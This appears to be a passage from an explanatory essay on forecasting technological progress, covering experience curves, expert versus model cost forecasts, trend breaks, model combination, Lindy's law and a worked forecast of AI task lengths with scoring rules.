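Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and scored its forecasts of later data. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was a close second. A formula combining the two fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Another formula, which had an extra variable, did worse than Wright's law at long range. Forecast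 errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two laws forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% every year, and cost data alone can't show which law is at work. The laws' forecasts differ only when the growth of production changes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, made this precise with data on 51 products. Wright's law can forecast clearly better only if production growth has fluctuated a lot, because otherwise the data don't show how cost responds to it. Their test also assumed that forecasters knew future production, which helps Wright's law.

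The nearest equivalent for AI is forecasting from training compute instead of the date. Because compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, both methods can fit the past equally well but give different forecasts if spending slows. Forecasts also depend on how experience is counted. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that, for machines that make hydrogen from water, several defensible versions of the learning model give materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate.

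*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on simple forecasting models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, where the research has moved from single-number forecasts towards tested error ranges. Those ranges can be very wide. In a 2026 forecast of solar power in 2050 from the same group, the top of the 90% range is 16 times the bottom (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*).

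### Experts and simple methods

Forecasters could ask experts on the technology instead of extrapolating the trend. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared earlier expert forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts made by applying Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available at various past dates.

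The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the study. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

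Both methods gave central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, probably because government policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. The six results are therefore not fully independent, since one common cause could have produced most of the misses. The same applies to AI, where a single change such as reasoning training affects nearly every benchmark.

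Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Asking experts different questions may help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each unit must be customised, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar products. For three energy technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

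For short-range forecasts of business and economic series, the best evidence comes from the competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982, in which contestants are scored on how well they forecast hidden values of many series. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) summarises the results. Simple smoothing methods beat more complex statistical models in the first competition, which used 1,001 series. A relatively simple method also won the third, in 2000, which used 3,003 series. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) tested popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 of those series, and eight traditional methods beat them at every forecast horizon.

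Machine learning has done better in the later forecasting competitions, the first of which had 100,000 time series. Someone forecasting AI trends has a handful of short series, which is much closer to the conditions in which simple methods won. But the competitions mostly covered forecasts of up to 18 months, and damped trends, which did well on the same kind of data, would have missed the recent speed-up in AI.

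### When the trend broke

DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data and had the sharpest breaks in its trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked its cost since 2001. The table uses figures from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Halving time |
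|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 4.9 months |
| October 2011 to October 2014 | $7,743 | $5,731 | 83 months |
| October 2014 to May 2022 | $5,731 | $562 | 27 months |

A forecaster extending the first trend in October 2007 would have predicted a cost of $1.3 million for October 2011, 168 times the actual figure. One who saw this error and switched to the fast trend in October 2011 would have predicted $46 for October 2014, when the actual cost was 124 times as high.

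The random walk would not have covered the first miss, which was about 4.5 standard deviations with K from the straight-line fit and shocks that carry over. The miss was caused by a change of method. NHGRI dates the break to January 2008, when its sequencing centres moved from an older chemical technique to "next-generation" machines, and the way of calculating the cost of a genome changed with them. Evidence that the new machines were coming could have warned a forecaster, but the earlier costs showed no sign of them.

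Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, instead fell below its trend. Intel's chips went from 25 million cycles a second in 1989 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years. Then growth almost stopped, because smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power and faster chips overheated. In 2024, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 billion cycles a second, several hundred times slower than if the old trend had continued.

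Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014, and every value from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the forecast range. But transistor counts were the wrong measure for a buyer who cared about the speed of a single program, which had not kept pace.

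Lasting breaks from a trend can also be favourable. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching cargo into space follows Wright's law closely, but with a break towards faster progress since 2010.

### From product costs to AI ability

The record of past cost forecasts applies best to AI prices, which are also costs per unit, although they have fallen faster than the cost of any product in the data. It applies less well to AI ability for several reasons, some of which suggest a wider error range and others a narrower one.

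Product costs are measured fairly precisely, but METR's estimate for a single AI can be off by a factor of two. The random-walk formula treats every change as permanent, including measurement errors that don't carry over to the next AI tested, so it makes the range too wide. Farmer and Lafond also estimate the drift from only the first and last values, which gives a lucky record at the end too much influence.

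The formula's error range is symmetric. For the seven-month trend, it implies a probability of about 6% that the best AI's task length will be shorter in two years than it is now. Technology costs can reverse in this way, as nuclear power's did when they rose, but the best AI's task length is a record and cannot fall, so the bottom of the range for AI is too low.

Other differences make the range too narrow. Unlike solar panels, AI now does part of the work of improving itself, so one fast year could lead to another more often than in the cost data. The technology closest to AI in speed of improvement is also the one whose trend broke twice by a factor of more than 100. But transistor costs fell by about 40% a year for 38 years with only moderate shocks.

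On balance, the cost record is better evidence for the shape of the error range than for its exact size. Errors should widen quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. Continuing the 3.6-month doubling time gives a forecast of 400 hours for November 2027. The one-standard-deviation range around it is 145 to 1,100 hours with the power-law K and 60 to 2,800 hours with the straight-line K. A forecaster who doubts the more extreme figures would need a reason specific to AI, such as that its growth rates have varied much less so far, though the record is short.

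## Combining several curves into one forecast

An error range around a single curve is only accurate if the curve has the right form. When several curves fit the past about equally well, as Moss found for METR's data, a forecaster can give each a weight and combine their forecasts.

### Ten models and one oil price

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a 1980 forecast of world oil prices by a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University. The group ran ten leading economic models under 12 scenarios, each a set of assumptions about matters such as supply and demand, and called one scenario a plausible middle case. Under that scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies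 had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

Draper redid the forecast using only what the group knew in 1980. He gave the middle scenario a weight of 32%, divided the rest among the other 11, and added random error around each model's figure. The median was still $39, but the 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. The actual price of $13 was outside this range too, just below the 1st percentile of $14. Combining the scenarios did not correct the forecast, but it gave investors some reason to hedge against a price they could otherwise have ignored.

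Suppose curve i has weight wᵢ, central forecast μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the weighted average of the central forecasts. The variance of the combined forecast is

Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The variance of a combined forecast is the average variance within the curves plus the variance due to disagreement between them. A forecaster who picks one curve treats the disagreement as zero. In Draper's oil forecast, differences between scenarios made up about 40% of the variance, differences between models another 40%, and random error 20%.

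A later study, *Multi‐model Forecasts of the West Texas Intermediate Crude Oil Spot Price*, similarly found that relying on a single "best" model understated the standard errors, and that combining models gave better forecasts.

### When combining makes a forecast more accurate

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger started the research on combining forecasts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a smaller average squared error than either set. If both forecasts are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weight for the first is

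σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors. With errors of 1 and 2, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight, and the typical error of the combination is 0.89.

The gain from combining forecasts depends on their errors being independent. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination in this example puts 100% of the weight on the better forecast. Forecasts of AI progress often extend the same METR measurements, so their errors are likely to be strongly correlated.

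Bates and Granger's result can also mislead someone setting an error range. Draper points out that a combination is less uncertain than its parts only if every part is right on average, and two curves that differ by a factor of ten cannot both be right on average. The average of the two curves may be a sensible central forecast, but the error range should cover both.

### Weights when the fit cannot decide

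Statisticians can weight models by how well each fits the data. Draper did this for the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in 1986. Engineers had data on damage to the rubber seals in shuttle boosters from 23 earlier flights, none launched below 53°F, and the forecast for the launch was 31°F. Five of Draper's six models were nearly identical over the observed temperatures, but at 31°F their average estimates of the probability of damage to a seal ranged from 54% to 97%. Three of these five each received between 28% and 30% of the weight, while the sixth model, in which temperature had no effect, received only 0.5%. Weighting by fit can therefore eliminate a bad model but still leave widely different forecasts.

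The other evidence for choosing weights comes from backtests, mechanisms and base rates. Draper suggests backtesting by forecasting from several past dates as if each were the present, then adjusting the weights until the forecast ranges contain the known outcomes about as often as they should. This needs many outcomes, but Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

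A mechanism can give forecasters a reason to expect a particular curve, as AI's growing role in AI research does for acceleration. But METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the speed-up at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Together, the mechanism and the limited evidence for it support giving acceleration substantial but not dominant weight.

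A base rate is how often similar trends have ended in the past. Forecasters rarely have a good set of similar trends for AI, so some use Lindy's law.

### Deriving Lindy's law

Suppose a trend will last T years in total, and someone observes it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The share of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, which means that a/T is more than a/(a + s). The probability of that is

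1 − a/(a + s)

This equals s / (a + s), the formula that gives the 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that a seven-year-old trend ends within two more years. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, illustrates this with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, the formula gives it about a one in 900 million chance of erupting in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives 86%.

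Alexander calls the usual start date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Starting in 2017 instead gives 18%, and starting in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, gives 50%.

The result also depends on the formula's assumption of a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that the trend's total life exceeds T is (a/T)^α, with α equal to 1. Alexander questions what this assumption means for AI. With α at 1, the median remaining life equals the trend's age but the mean is infinite. For the mean to equal the age, α must be 2, which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

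Lindy's law also ignores everything known about the trend except its age. For example, companies are already building the data centres they will use in late 2028, which makes a sudden shortage of computing power before then less likely. The law also does not describe what happens after a trend ends, when growth could become faster.

### A worked forecast from November 2026

Faisal reported a task length of one work week for the best AI in November 2026, so the forecast starts from 40 hours. This figure is rounded, and most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates. The table gives four cases.

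| Case | Assumption | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow line | Doubles every 7 months | 130 hours (3.3 times) | 430 hours (11 times) |
| Fast line | Doubles every 3.6 months | 400 hours (10 times) | 4,100 hours (100 times) |
| Levelling | Logistic curve starting at the fast rate, with a ceiling of 200 hours | 160 hours (4.1 times) | 200 hours (4.9 times) |
| Accelerating | First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less time than the last | 580 hours (14 times) | 55,000 hours (1,400 times) |

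The ceiling of 200 hours and the 10% are guesses, because the data fix neither.

Each case also needs its own error range. Suppose today's measurement, the later measurement used to check the forecast, and each year's random shocks all contribute a typical error of half a doubling. If these errors are independent, their squares add, so the total typical error is 0.87 doublings after one year and 1 doubling after two. Farmer and Lafond's error formula would give a wider range, but much of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the growth rate, which the four cases already represent.

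The weights come from two calculations. Lindy's law gives a probability of 18% to 50% that the trend changes within two years, depending on the start date. The two curved cases get 15% each, because their total of 30% is within that range and the law doesn't indicate the direction of a change. The two straight lines share the other 70%. In the backtest from late 2025, the long-run rate predicted 17 hours and the recent rate predicted 56. The outcome was about 40 hours, which was 2.4 times as probable under the recent rate, given the error range above. Starting from equal odds, that favors the recent rate by about 70 to 30, so the fast line gets 50% and the slow line 20%. One backtest is weak evidence, and another forecaster could defend quite different weights.

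The next table compares these main weights with a cautious set (slow 40%, fast 25%, levelling 30%, accelerating 5%) and a bold set (slow 10%, fast 45%, levelling 5%, accelerating 40%). The figures are task lengths in hours. The 10th percentile, for instance, is the length at which the curves' probabilities of a shorter one, each multiplied by the curve's weight, add up to 10%.

| Weights | 2027: 10th percentile | 2027: median | 2027: 90th percentile | 2028: 10th percentile | 2028: median | 2028: 90th percentile |
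|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast line only | 190 | 400 | 870 | 1,700 | 4,100 | 9,900 |
| Main | 100 | 310 | 830 | 200 | 2,800 | 41,000 |
| Cautious | 75 | 190 | 580 | 130 | 490 | 7,300 |
| Bold | 140 | 420 | 1,000 | 470 | 6,900 | 88,000 |

For 2027, the fast line alone gives a range almost as wide as the main weights do. For 2028, its range spans a factor of six, while the main weights give a range of five weeks to 20 years of work, a factor of about 200.

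After about a year, the weights matter more than the data, so better measurements would help with the first year of the forecast but not much with the second. If today's true task length is twice METR's figure, every number in the table doubles, whatever the date. Moving from the cautious weights to the bold ones multiplies the median by 2.2 after one year and by 14 after two. Draper's formula leads to the same conclusion. Under the main weights, disagreement between the cases makes up 45% of the variance (in doublings) in 2027 and 87% in 2028.

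The top of the range is the least reliable part. If each doubling in the accelerating case took 5% less time than the one before, rather than 10% less, the 90th percentile for 2028 under the main weights would fall from 41,000 hours to 11,000, while the median would hardly change.

Averaging the task lengths directly would be worse still. For 2028, the weighted average of the four central forecasts is about 10,000 hours, and about four-fifths of that comes from the accelerating case, which has 15% of the weight. By November 2029, that case reaches infinity and so does the average, while the median and percentiles stay finite.

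### What would change the weights

New measurements can separate the four cases, but not quickly. The central forecasts for May 2027 are 72 hours (slow), 103 (levelling), 127 (fast) and 133 (accelerating), close enough that ordinary measurement error could hide the differences. Waiting a year is more informative. If METR measured 150 hours in November 2027, the main weights would shift to about 40% slow, 31% levelling, 27% fast and 2% accelerating, close to the cautious set. If it measured 700 hours, they would shift to 68% fast and 30% accelerating.

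Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers choose such triggers in advance. One example is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. If a project of two working weeks meets that trigger, the fast line reaches it in about March 2027 and the slow line in June.

### Scoring the forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. If the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), their expected penalty is smallest if they state 70%. If the penalty is the absolute gap, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

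One proper scoring rule for an 80% range adds the range's width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The 2027 range is 2.2 doublings wide using the fast line alone and 3.1 using the main weights. If the outcome is 400 hours, both ranges contain it, so the fast line scores better, 2.2 against 3.1. If the outcome is 130 hours, the fast line's range misses it by about half a doubling and scores about 7.4, while the wider range still contains it and scores 3.1.

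An overconfident forecaster can score well on a single outcome by luck, so forecasters should score their forecasts across many dates and series. Nguyen and Fithian used several proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating task lengths.

### When one kind of error costs more

A forecast that is too high can do very different harm from one that is too low. A company that borrows to build for demand that never arrives loses money, as many investors did after the oil forecasts. A government that prepares too late for a dangerous AI capability, because it expected it to arrive later, may not be able to catch up.

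Suppose each doubling by which a plan falls short does nine times as much harm as each doubling by which it overshoots. The plan that does the least harm on average is then the one for the 90th percentile, because 9/(9 + 1) is 90%. Under the main weights, that means preparing for tasks of 830 hours in November 2027, although the median is 310. If overshooting were nine times as harmful instead, the best plan would be for the 10th percentile, 100 hours. As Sarma and colleagues note, two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently. The adjustment belongs in the plan, because a forecaster who builds it into the probabilities makes them useless to anyone who weighs the two errors differently, and will also score worse under a proper scoring rule.

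### A checklist

These questions apply equally to making a forecast and to judging someone else's.

| Step | Question | Answer for the worked forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Does it track what matters, and can it rise as far as the forecast? | Only for software tasks with checkable results. Naam found far shorter task lengths in company work |
| Points | Which AIs count, and could the latest one be a lucky record? | One rounded figure for the best AI, with half a doubling of error |
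| Window | Does the period include a change in the trend? | Yes, so it uses both the long-run and the recent rate |
| Curve | Which other curves fit about as well? | Four cases, two of them with guessed constants |
| Interval | Does it include disagreement between the curves? | Yes, 87% of the variance in 2028 |
| Backtest | How would the method have done from earlier dates? | Only one year tested: one rate too low, the other too high |
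| Revision | Which result would change the forecast, and when will it be known? | A measurement near 150 or 700 hours in November 2027 |
| Scoring | Which proper rule applies, and on what date? | The range score above, in November 2027 and 2028 |
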